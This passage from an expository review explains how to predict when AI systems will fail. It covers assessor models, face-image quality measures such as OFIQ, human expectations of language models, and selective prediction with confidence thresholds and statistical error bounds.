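| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model does, but they are better calibrated, with an average error of 0.011 against 0.043. On unfamiliar benchmarks, they are better at both ranking and calibration, while the embedding assessor falls slightly below chance.

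That collapse helps to explain why the results on familiar tasks look so much better than those in *PredictaBoard*. GPT-4o gets 98.9% of questions right on an ADeLe benchmark about calculating dates and 27.2% on one about chemistry. An assessor can therefore do well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from, even if it can't tell hard chemistry questions from easy ones. The embedding assessor's AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.852 on familiar tasks and 0.398 on benchmarks left out of training. Within MMLU-Pro alone, where this shortcut is less useful, much richer embeddings reached only about 0.7. An office that handles one kind of case is likely to get an AUROC closer to 0.7.

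The most accurate target model in these tests was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions worsened mainly for o1 and the other reasoning models. The AUROC of the demand ratings fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still had a fair chance of success at level 5, so an assessor had few failures to learn from. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the scales would need harder questions to be of much use in predicting their failures.

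The ratings also take time. Training the assessor takes about four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model, but a language model has to rate every new question on each scale before the assessor can make a prediction. Six of the scales gave nearly the same accuracy, so using only those would reduce the work. Producing a score would probably still take longer than the few hundredths of a second that Ni and colleagues measured for the probes.

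### Predicting a new model from 100 answers

Developers replace language models often, and each replacement makes the old assessor out of date. Training a new one can mean grading thousands more answers. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to avoid this by reusing the records of earlier models. (The Generalized Correctness Models mentioned earlier also learn from the records of several models.)

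Researchers choose about 100 reference questions and note which of them each earlier model got right. They then train a single assessor on all the earlier models' results, giving it the features of a question and the model's results on the reference questions. A new model only has to answer the reference questions, and the assessor can then predict its success on others. In most of the best versions, the features measured how similar the new question was to each reference question. Such an assessor can learn that a model which fails one reference question will probably fail similar questions.

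One of their two tests used 37,529 reasoning questions and 14 OpenAI models. They trained the assessor on results from models up to GPT-3.5, then used it to predict the results of four versions of GPT-4. When the new questions came from the same mix of tasks, the assessor did only slightly worse than one trained on the new model's own full record. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods, and using more than about 100 helped little.

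The method saves less than it first appears to. The full record had 21,016 training answers and 5,254 validation answers, but assessors trained on a random 3,000 of the training answers usually did almost as well. The method also requires someone to collect full records for the earlier models.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested predictions on unfamiliar tasks by leaving out whole types of reasoning, such as arithmetic or causal questions. The predictions were generally poor, and no method was consistently best. Even assessors trained on the new model's full record often did badly. The researchers suggest that the embeddings may miss what makes a question hard, or that the models may be partly unpredictable because their answers vary by chance.

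### Choosing what the assessor learns to predict

So far, every result has been either right or wrong. Many tasks have degrees of failure, and the developer must then decide which measure of error the assessor should predict. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) found in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* that predicting the measure the organisation cares about is not always best.

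One of their examples is a model that estimates how much energy a household uses. The company wants to give advice only where the squared error will be small. It could train an assessor to predict the squared error directly. Alternatively, the assessor could predict a compressed version of the error, which the company converts back afterwards. Their compressed version, the logistic error, is

L = 2 / (1 + e^(−B × error)) − 1, with B = ln 3 / average error

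where the error is its size regardless of direction. Suppose the average error is 10 units. Errors of 10, 30 and 100 units have squared errors of 100, 900 and 10,000, so the worst household dominates the training. Their logistic errors are 0.5, 0.93 and almost exactly 1. If the largest errors are mostly bad luck, an assessor that tries to fit them learns little of use, and compressing them lets it concentrate on the ordinary cases.

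Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 20 problems with data in tables. Where the model had to estimate a quantity, as in the energy example, the compressed version helped even when the aim was to predict absolute or squared error. Giving the assessor more information, such as whether the model guessed too high or too low, did not generally help. The tests did not include language models, so the finding is a reason to compare several measures rather than to adopt the logistic one.

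With right-or-wrong results, the developer still has to choose how to penalise the assessor's own mistakes. Suppose the assessor gives one question a 60% chance of success and another a 99% chance, and the model fails both. The squared penalties are 0.36 and 0.98, a ratio of 2.7. With the logarithmic penalty, −ln(1 − a), where a is the predicted chance of success, they are 0.92 and 4.61, a ratio of five. Both penalties are lowest in the long run when the assessor's probabilities are accurate, but the logarithmic one more heavily penalises confident mistakes like the second, which a routing system would let through without human review.

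### The need for graded data

The main objection to assessors is that they need graded results from the same kind of task they will be used on. A hospital that wants to predict a model's errors on discharge letters can't rely on the model's record in mathematics. If the hospital first has to grade thousands of letters, it does much of the work it hoped to save. All the tests on unfamiliar tasks support this objection to some degree.

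Advocates reply that better features reduce the need for matching data. Demand ratings mean the same thing in chemistry as in law, and an assessor using them still achieved an AUROC of 0.747 on benchmarks absent from its training data. Zhou and colleagues expect that training on questions with more combinations of demands would make predictions as good on new tasks as on familiar ones. This is reasonable, but they have not shown it. The gap between new and familiar tasks was widest for the reasoning models, which are closest to the models people use now.

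The objection is weaker for an organisation that regularly handles similar cases. Its reviewers grade the model's results as part of their work, but only for the cases the system sends them. To learn about the errors the system misses, the organisation would also have to check a random sample of the cases the model handled alone.

Grading is harder for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. The assessors described here predict success on single questions whose answers a grader can check. Zhou and colleagues warn that open-ended and agent tasks may need better automatic graders, and Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 report that people could not reliably anticipate the failures of a software engineering agent. An agent may also take hours over one task, so collecting several thousand graded examples would take far longer than it does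 for exam questions.

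## Quality and difficulty as people judge them

An assessor needs graded results from the target model before it can predict anything. People can judge a photo or question immediately, without match scores, access to the model or a record of its past answers, so an organisation can keep using their judgement after changing supplier. People can also explain what is wrong. A traveller who is told "Your head is turned" knows what to do next, which would not be clear from a score of 31.

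Best-Rowden and Jain (2017), in *Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction*, point out that ordinary people recognise faces every day but never identify anyone by fingerprint or iris. They cite a 2016 comparison in which people did better than the automated systems of the time on very poor face images. People who are this good at recognising faces might also know which images will be difficult for a machine.

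Many passport and immigration agencies have staff check photos by eye. According to *Quality Measures in Biometric Systems*, repetitive checking makes inspectors tired and bored, and training them on the weaknesses of a particular recognition system can cost too much.

### A crowd's ratings of 13,233 faces

Best-Rowden and Jain collected human ratings for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 web photos of 5,749 people. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw two faces side by side and indicated which had better quality, or that the two were similar. Comparing two pictures is easier than scoring each out of five, and it avoids differences in how generously people score. Each worker judged 1,001 pairs, including six with an obvious answer and 21 repeats to check consistency. The researchers accepted the work of 194 people and paid each $5.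 Collecting the ratings took less than a day.

Each worker had judged only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. The researchers filled the gaps with matrix completion, which estimates the missing entries of a table by assuming that its rows follow a few common patterns. This produced a rating from every worker for every picture, and each picture's human label was the median of its 194 ratings.

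The workers often disagreed. The rank correlation between two workers' ratings averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A large crowd can still give a stable answer. If the workers' disagreements are independent, a standard formula from psychometrics says that the average ratings of two groups of k workers should correlate at about

0.37k / (1 + 0.37(k − 1))

which is 0.82 for groups of 8 and 0.99 for groups of 194. A passport office with one inspector per photo gets no benefit from this averaging.

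Best-Rowden and Jain also computed matcher labels, using the z-scores described earlier, for two commercial matchers and one research matcher. They chose the best picture of each person by hand as the reference, so even these labels depended partly on human judgement. They then trained a separate program to predict each kind of label from a single picture. Human ratings were somewhat easier to predict than matcher labels. On people absent from the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual labels was 0.585 for the human ratings and 0.558, 0.459 and 0.442 for the matcher labels.

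Discarding the pictures that people rated lowest reduced false non-matches for all three matchers, but discarding by actual matcher label reduced them far faster. This advantage disappeared with predicted labels. Discarding the worst 5% of pictures lowered the false non-match rate by about 2 percentage points using either predicted human ratings or predicted matcher labels.

These findings are compatible because the actual matcher labels come from the same match scores that determine the errors. Discarding pictures by these labels therefore relies on already knowing the outcome, and a system can obtain the labels only by running the comparison it was meant to avoid. Suppose 10 of 100 pictures fail to match. In six, the face is turned away or in deep shadow. The other four look fine but match badly with their reference pictures. The matcher labels rank all ten lowest, while human ratings identify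 only the six. A program that receives one picture at a time also identifies only the six, whichever labels it learned from, because nothing in the other four shows that they will fail to match.

Best-Rowden and Jain offer a similar explanation, that matcher labels are hard to predict because each matcher has its own peculiarities and because the score also depends on the second picture. A better program could learn some of those peculiarities, so the tie may not hold for every predictor.

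Another of their tests supports the claim that human ratings remain useful when the matcher comes from a different vendor. They applied the program trained on the crowd's ratings to IJB-A, a harder collection with several pictures or video frames on each side of a comparison. The program chose which pictures to compare, so no cases were discarded. At a false match rate of 1%, the false non-match rate fell from 42.0% to 28.5% for a commercial matcher and from 47.7% to 31.5% for the research matcher. Programs trained on matcher labels did well with the commercial matcher but much worse with the research one.

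### When visible quality predicts failure

An earlier experiment found a much weaker link between human and machine judgements. Adler and Dembinsky (2006), in *Human vs. Automatic Measurement of Biometric Sample Quality*, asked eight volunteers to rate 98 police mugshots of 29 people from 1 to 5. They also derived a quality value for each picture from the match scores of six commercial face recognition algorithms, assuming that the expected score for two pictures is the product of their qualities. Three pictures of one person are enough to solve for their qualities. If the pairwise scores are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the qualities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

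They did the same for 84 iris images with one algorithm. The table gives the average correlations.

| Comparison | Faces | Irises |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.613 | 0.723 |
| Between algorithms | 0.534 | only one algorithm |
| Between people and algorithms | 0.234 | 0.175 |

People's quality ratings agreed with each other, as did the algorithms', but there was little agreement between people and algorithms. For irises, the volunteers seem to have rated sharper images higher. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.458 with a software measure of sharpness, compared with −0.036 for the algorithm's quality values.

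The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference from the later study. Adler and Dembinsky used only frontal mugshots, which gave the volunteers few obvious faults to notice. Web photos include turned heads, hats and deep shadows, and such obvious faults are also likely to cause matching errors. Even among the mugshots, people and algorithms gave the lowest average rating to the same face. Human judgement may therefore be least useful when nearly all the pictures are acceptable, which is when passport offices rely on it most.

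Fu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Insight into Measuring Face Image Utility*, studied the same issue with software in place of people. They tested 25 quality measures on three face recognition systems. Ten were general image metrics, which rate any picture for faults such as noise, blur and compression. Several of these learned from human ratings, so they roughly stand in for perceived quality. Other measures were simple, such as average brightness or the distance between the eyes, and six were networks built to estimate a face picture's utility. The table shows the false non-match rate after discarding the 20% of pictures ranked worst by the best measure of each type.

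| Pictures and recognition system | Face utility network | General image metric | Simple measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, ArcFace | 0.49% | 0.93% | 0.53% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, SphereFace | 1.44% | 4.26% | 3.73% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, FaceNet | 0.75% | 2.39% | 1.79% |
| VGGFace2, ArcFace | 7.51% | 8.47% | 8.67% |
| VGGFace2, SphereFace | 20.39% | 30.71% | 28.38% |
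| VGGFace2, FaceNet | 13.69% | 20.59% | 19.36% |

The utility networks did best in all six settings, by a wide margin in most. General image metrics still helped on VGGFace2, where picture quality varies more. On a third collection, of carefully controlled portraits, the recognition systems made almost no errors, so it was impossible to tell whether any measure was useful. Fu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture influenced some of the scores. The general metrics' scores depended partly on the background, while the utility networks' scores depended mainly on the face.

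The results suggest that a good utility network can outperform perceived quality, unlike the 2017 programs. But general metrics reflect human judgement less well than ratings from a crowd asked specifically about faces. The wording of the question given to raters may also matter. In *Subjective Versus Objective Face Image Quality Evaluation For Face Recognition* (2019), 26 participants rated how easy it was to recognise the face in smartphone pictures. Their ratings outperformed measures from an older ISO/IEC report on face quality.

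### Closeness to a standard portrait

Passport clerks usually check a photo against written rules, such as facing the camera with a closed mouth in front of a plain background. Conformance is how closely a picture follows such rules. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025) sets requirements for software that measures it. The software compares a picture's properties with those of a "canonical face image", often the portrait specified for travel documents.

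A picture can have high conformance without high perceived quality or utility, and vice versa. A studio portrait with dramatic side lighting and a broad smile may look excellent but break several rules. A photo in front of patterned wallpaper breaks the background rule, but a matcher that crops the picture to the face may still match it correctly. A passport photo that follows every rule may fail to match nine years later because its owner has aged.

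The standard defines one overall score and 27 separate measures. Some concern the capture, such as sharpness and even lighting, and others the person, such as open eyes and head angle. The software must implement 23 of these 28 for identity documents, 15 for enrolling someone in a system and seven for a live picture used immediately. The live requirements cover the overall score, eye distance, head size and whether the frame cuts off the face. Identity documents have the longest list partly because people also need to examine the portrait, possibly for ten years.

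Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ) is the standard's reference implementation. The German Federal Office for Information Security leads the project and released the first stable version in August 2024. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and visa databases, supports OFIQ because it is free to inspect and doesn't tie the agency to one vendor. According to the University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think*, the separate measures also show the user exactly which aspect of a picture is at fault. This preserves the main practical advantage of a human inspector.

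OFIQ also uses a neural network to produce an overall score, which *Face Image Quality Assessment*, an overview of the project, describes as predictive of recognition performance. OFIQ thus combines an estimate of utility with checks of conformance. Wayman calls these two ideas of quality "performance" and "conformance" and recommends that every part of the ISO/IEC series accept both.

The separate measures would be a poor basis for deciding which pictures to discard. Fu and colleagues tested eight such measures from the 2010 report that the new standard replaced, and none worked consistently. Eye distance was the best of them on VGGFace2, but on Labeled Faces in the Wild with ArcFace it left an error rate of 0.90%, compared with 0.53% for average brightness. Eye distance in pixels depends on the camera and on any later resizing, so it means little in a collection of pictures from many sources.

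### What people expect of language models

Questions don't have visible flaws such as blur or bad lighting, so people have to guess whether a language model will answer one correctly, based on how hard it seems or what the model has got right before. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied guesses based on a model's previous answers. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such responses on questions from 79 tasks.

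For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the participants did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed consistent patterns that a small language model could learn to predict from the questions. Someone who sees a correct answer in university physics may reasonably expect correct answers in school mathematics but conclude nothing about Japanese literature. Such reasoning works well for judging other people, but language models do not always have the same mix of abilities as people.

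Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a better model produces worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. After trying both, a user correctly restricts the first model to arithmetic but wrongly concludes that the second can do any mathematics. If the user then gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions, it gets them all right. If the user gives the second model 100 questions of each of the three types, it gets 200 of the 300 right, an error rate of 33%, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

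Their evaluation of real models showed a similar effect. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes had minor consequences, but larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse when the consequences were serious, because a short interaction made people overconfident in them. The participants judged hypothetical models in 2024, and people with more experience of today's models may have different expectations.

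### Tasks that people find easy

Later studies compare how difficult tasks are for people and for models. Zhou and colleagues started their work on demand ratings from the observation that a model may solve very hard university mathematics and still fail at some basic arithmetic. Arithmetic on small numbers is no longer a good example, but the mismatch continues on other tasks.

In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models attempted tasks that economists use in experiments to make participants exert effort. The models got 100% of the additions right, but only 37% of the tasks that involved typing out a string of characters and 27.2% of those that involved counting zeros. Economists had considered addition more demanding than the other two. As people would expect, the models also did badly on Sudoku, at 25%.

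Word puzzles show the same mismatch within a single kind of task. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people easily found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", but models missed them more than 92% of the time, though the words were clearly in their vocabulary. Puzzle difficulty correlated more strongly between models (0.457 on average) than between any model and people.

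People's failures do not seem to match models' failures more closely when the people are experts. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested both on programs deliberately made hard to read. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, tended to fail on the same programs as people, but the correlation was only about 0.24 to 0.30 and was similar across all three levels of programming experience. Models not trained to reason this way showed no significant correlation with any group.

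*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the face study. It used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty value based on many students' results. The researchers trained probes on models' internal activations, taken before the model began to answer, to predict either this value or the model's own success rate. As with faces, the human label was easier to predict, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

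Part of the reason may be noise in the success rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, each rate came from only five attempts. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, all five attempts will succeed about a third of the time, and the model will appear never to fail on that problem.

Again, the target that was easier to predict was not more useful. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the students' actual difficulty values did, at every level of reasoning effort. In the face study, the model-based and human-based measures did equally well. One likely reason for the difference is that a question has no second image to complicate the prediction.

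As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and the students' fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. This seems to conflict with the result on unreadable code, where only the reasoning models resembled people. Both could be true if models become more like people as they learn to work through a problem, then less like them once they solve most of what people find hard. The few remaining failures need not be related to human difficulty. If so, human judgement will become less useful for predicting failures as models improve, though the evidence comes from one fairly small model on one set of problems.

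Asking a language model how hard people would find a question works poorly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with real student difficulty, below the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. The more advanced models overestimated the students and agreed with one another more than with the students' results. Language models' activations may contain more information about difficulty than their stated estimates. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), a probe trained on activations predicted student difficulty on competition problems with a correlation of up to 0.88.

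A single human rating of difficulty is therefore a risky basis for routing. An office that reviews only the questions its staff find hard will check many that the model gets right and miss the model's mistakes on questions that look easy.

Human concepts of difficulty work better when people separate them into parts. OFIQ does this for the faults of a portrait, and Zhou and colleagues' scales do it for the demands of a question. The parts also help explain a predicted failure. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

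Such an explanation can show a user what to change. Ten simple sums in one exercise are harder than a single sum because errors accumulate, although the mathematics is no more advanced. The scale for the amount of work measures this added difficulty, and the user can ask for each sum separately.

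## Selective prediction: answering only above a confidence threshold

Selective prediction computes a confidence score from the target model's output rather than from how hard a case looks to people. The system uses answers that score above a threshold and defers the rest. Advocates argue that a good score and an adjustable threshold are enough, without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that applications with different tolerances for error can use the same model, because each can set its own threshold.

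### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs d, measured in the same units. If an answer has probability p of being right, using it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Sending it to review costs d. The system should therefore use the answer when

1 − p ≤ d, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − d

This is Chow's rule, described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error costs $100 and a review costs $10, d is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected cost of $5, so using it is cheaper than reviewing it. At 80%, the expected cost is $20, so review is cheaper.

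The calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they get 5% of cases wrong, the cost of a review rises to 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the threshold falls to 0.85.

The same rule applies to the 1,000 inputs in the opening example. With d = 0.1 and perfect reviewers, the total cost is 100 with no reviews, 65 with 100 reviews (55 remaining errors plus 10 for the reviews), 50 with 200 and 60 with 500. Of these options, 200 reviews gives the lowest total. The second hundred cases have an error rate of 25%, which is above d, so reviewing them lowers the total. The next 300 contain only 20 errors, a rate of 6.7%, which is below d, so reviewing them raises it.

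Chow also related the error rate to the share of cases rejected. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89 means the system answers another 50 cases. Each has a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong, so the system should make about five more errors. An organisation can estimate this increase without grading any answers if the probabilities are accurate.

The decision to answer or send a case to review depends only on which side of the threshold the case falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a review cost of 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Inaccurate probabilities do harm when they move cases across the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the model that stated an average confidence of about 96% on AIME 2024 and got 43% right would probably give most of its wrong answers without review. *Multiple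 Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data.

### Trading risk against coverage

Organisations often can't quantify the harm of an error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad a needless handover is compared with a mistake. It may be easier to set a maximum error rate, such as 2%, and find the highest coverage that stays within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this approach with Chow's, which needs numerical penalties for errors and rejections but no limit on the error rate.

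*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) examines which combinations of risk and coverage are achievable with a given amount of training data. It focuses on the extreme case in which the system must never make an error on the cases it accepts.

Suppose a rule labels a whole number from 1 to 100 "high" if it reaches some unknown cut-off, and "low" otherwise. The training examples show that 40 is low and 45 is high, so the cut-off must be from 41 to 45. All five possible rules label every number up to 40 low and every number from 45 up high, but they give different labels for 41 to 44. A system that answers only when all the remaining rules give the same label can never be wrong, and the range where it doesn't answer shrinks with more examples.

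El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other zero-risk method can achieve higher coverage. With a finite list of candidate rules, the rejected share falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With an infinite list, the system must reject everything in some cases. These results assume that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops this assumption and aims to match the best candidate rule on the accepted cases, but the exact method requires too much computation to be practical.

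These results count against the simplest version of the threshold view, because the best selection rule in the error-free setting does not use a confidence threshold. But nobody can list all the rules a language model might have learned and compare their answers, so practical systems use a score and a threshold. Their performance depends on how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

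### Three scores for a language model's answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Sequence probability is the product of these probabilities. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence probability of 0.684. The product falls as answers get longer, so 20 tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36. Many researchers therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which amounts to taking their geometric mean. The short answer then gets 0.88 and the long one 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, report that this adjustment often works but has little theoretical justification.

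Sequence probability requires only one answer. Its main weakness is that it measures confidence in the wording as well as the meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability even though they are the same answer. In some small models, the score is instead too high. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes models that answer multiple-choice questions in a few tokens and give each answer a probability above 0.999, even when it is wrong, so no threshold can separate good answers from bad ones.

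Sample agreement avoids token probabilities. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses tokens, and uses the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy uses the same samples but takes account of all the answers. It involves these steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, often ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model usually makes this judgement.
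3. Calculate each group's share of the samples, p.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, adding over the groups.

Suppose someone asks ten times when the small town's second railway station closed. Six answers give 1964 in various wordings, three give 1966 and one gives 1959. Agreement is 0.6, and the semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

H would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each gave a different year. Entropy can also distinguish cases with the same agreement. If six answers gave 1964 and the other four each gave a different year, agreement would still be 0.6, but H would rise to 1.23. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "1964" would have the maximum entropy.

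Farquhar and colleagues' full method weights each answer by its sequence probability. The version above only counts answers, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable, and it performed about as well in their tests.

Grouping can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the system put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, although either answer would have been acceptable. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) had a similar problem in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* when they asked for the capital of Australia. Several answers named Canberra but added invented details, which pushed the entropy almost to its maximum. They solved this by extracting a short final answer before grouping.

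To score longer texts, in this case biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues first split each text into separate factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, added the original claim, and computed the entropy. Averaging the entropy over a claim's questions gave each claim its own score, so a reviewer could check a doubtful date without rereading the whole biography.

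Agreement between samples also tends to overstate confidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. In ten samples, the more common answer will have an average share of 62%, because chance usually puts one answer ahead. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* by choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another, which averages 50% in this example. In most of their tests on five leading commercial models, the corrected score had a lower calibration error than the models' stated confidence.

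### A threshold with a guarantee

None of these scores alone shows what error rate a threshold will produce. To find out, an organisation needs a calibration set of cases on which it has graded the model's answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure that works with any score. For each candidate threshold, the organisation counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target.

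Suppose a threshold accepts 500 calibration answers, of which 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher, since the sample may have been lucky. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate b at which 10 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from j = 0 to 10) C(500, j) bʲ (1 − b)⁵⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05

Here C(500, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are wrong. The solution is about 3.4%. The threshold therefore meets a 5% target with 95% confidence, but not a 3% target, even though the observed error rate was 2%.

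Hoeffding's bound is easier to calculate but looser:

0.02 + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 500)) = 0.075

This bound is 7.5%, so the organisation would have to reject the same threshold for a target of 5%. The choice of bound can therefore affect how many cases go to review.

Trying many thresholds also raises the chance that one passes by luck. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 20 independent checks, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 64%. Real thresholds share most of their cases, so the checks are not independent, but choosing the most permissive threshold that passes still favours one that passed by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance by the number of thresholds, which leaves 0.25% for each of the 20. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 10 errors in 500 then rises to about 4.5%, still within the 5% target for the error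 rate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv make this correction smaller by checking fewer thresholds. They try a threshold in the middle of the range, move up or down depending on whether it passes, and repeat. With about 5,000 graded images, the search takes 13 checks. They tested it on an image classifier that was right about 93.5% of the time, with a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence. The classifier answered on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

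Dong and Shinnou's proof divides the allowance among a list of thresholds fixed in advance. In their experiments, however, they try every score in the calibration set as a threshold and apply the full allowance to each. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. Their published algorithm doesn't stop there, so the proof doesn't cover its results.

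The guarantee also assumes that calibration cases and future cases come from the same distribution, and that the model and its settings stay the same. A new type of customer or a model update can invalidate the guarantee. The error rate is an average over all accepted cases, so it may be much higher in a particular group. The procedure counts only the errors that graders recognise, so lenient grading makes the threshold too low.

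Conformal methods offer a different guarantee, usually for a set of answers. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions and gives each option a probability. Each option's score is one minus its probability. A conformal method computes the correct option's score on each of 99 graded questions and uses the 90th smallest as a cutoff. For a new question, it returns every option that scores at or below the cutoff. If the new question comes from the same distribution as the graded ones, the set will contain the correct option at least 90% of the time.

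A system can use these sets for routing by accepting an answer when it is the only one in its set and sending the other cases to a person. The error rate among accepted answers can then exceed 10%, because the 90% applies to all questions together. For example, if 100 of 1,000 sets lack the correct option and all 100 are among the 600 sets with a single answer, 16.7% of accepted answers are wrong. Dong and Shinnou therefore bound the error rate among accepted answers directly.

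### How far the scores reduce errors

Dong and Shinnou tested the procedure on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten samples. The table gives results for three of them with the Clopper–Pearson bound and a target error rate of 5%. The researchers randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times, and the last column counts the splits in which no threshold passed.

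| Benchmark and model | Errors with no review | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers | No threshold found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 4.4% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 86 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 0 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0 |
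| TriviaQA, Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 56.7% | 3.7% | 0 |

On the commonsense questions, the threshold cut Llama's error rate by more than four fifths, but about 61% of the questions would have gone to review. Vicuna's 5.5% is above the target because it averages only the 14 divisions in which a threshold passed, some of them probably by luck. Finding no threshold counts as a success under the guarantee, so the error rate for those 14 alone can exceed 5%. On the TriviaQA questions, the researchers marked an answer right if its text was similar enough to the reference answer. Some wrong answers may have passed this test, which would make the measured error rates too low.

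The choice of confidence score makes a large difference. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of the answers withheld using token probabilities were wrong, compared with 85% using semantic entropy at the same coverage. If a model gets 40% of its answers wrong and the system withholds 30% of all answers, the formula given earlier puts the error rate among the remaining answers at about 32% with token probabilities and 21% with semantic entropy.

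Other comparisons agree only in part. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no advantage from sampling five answers instead of one. The researchers tested how well each measure identified the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B could solve. On a scale from 0 to 1, semantic entropy scored 0.75, sample agreement 0.78, and the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76. Averaging token probabilities may therefore hide the one doubtful step that matters.

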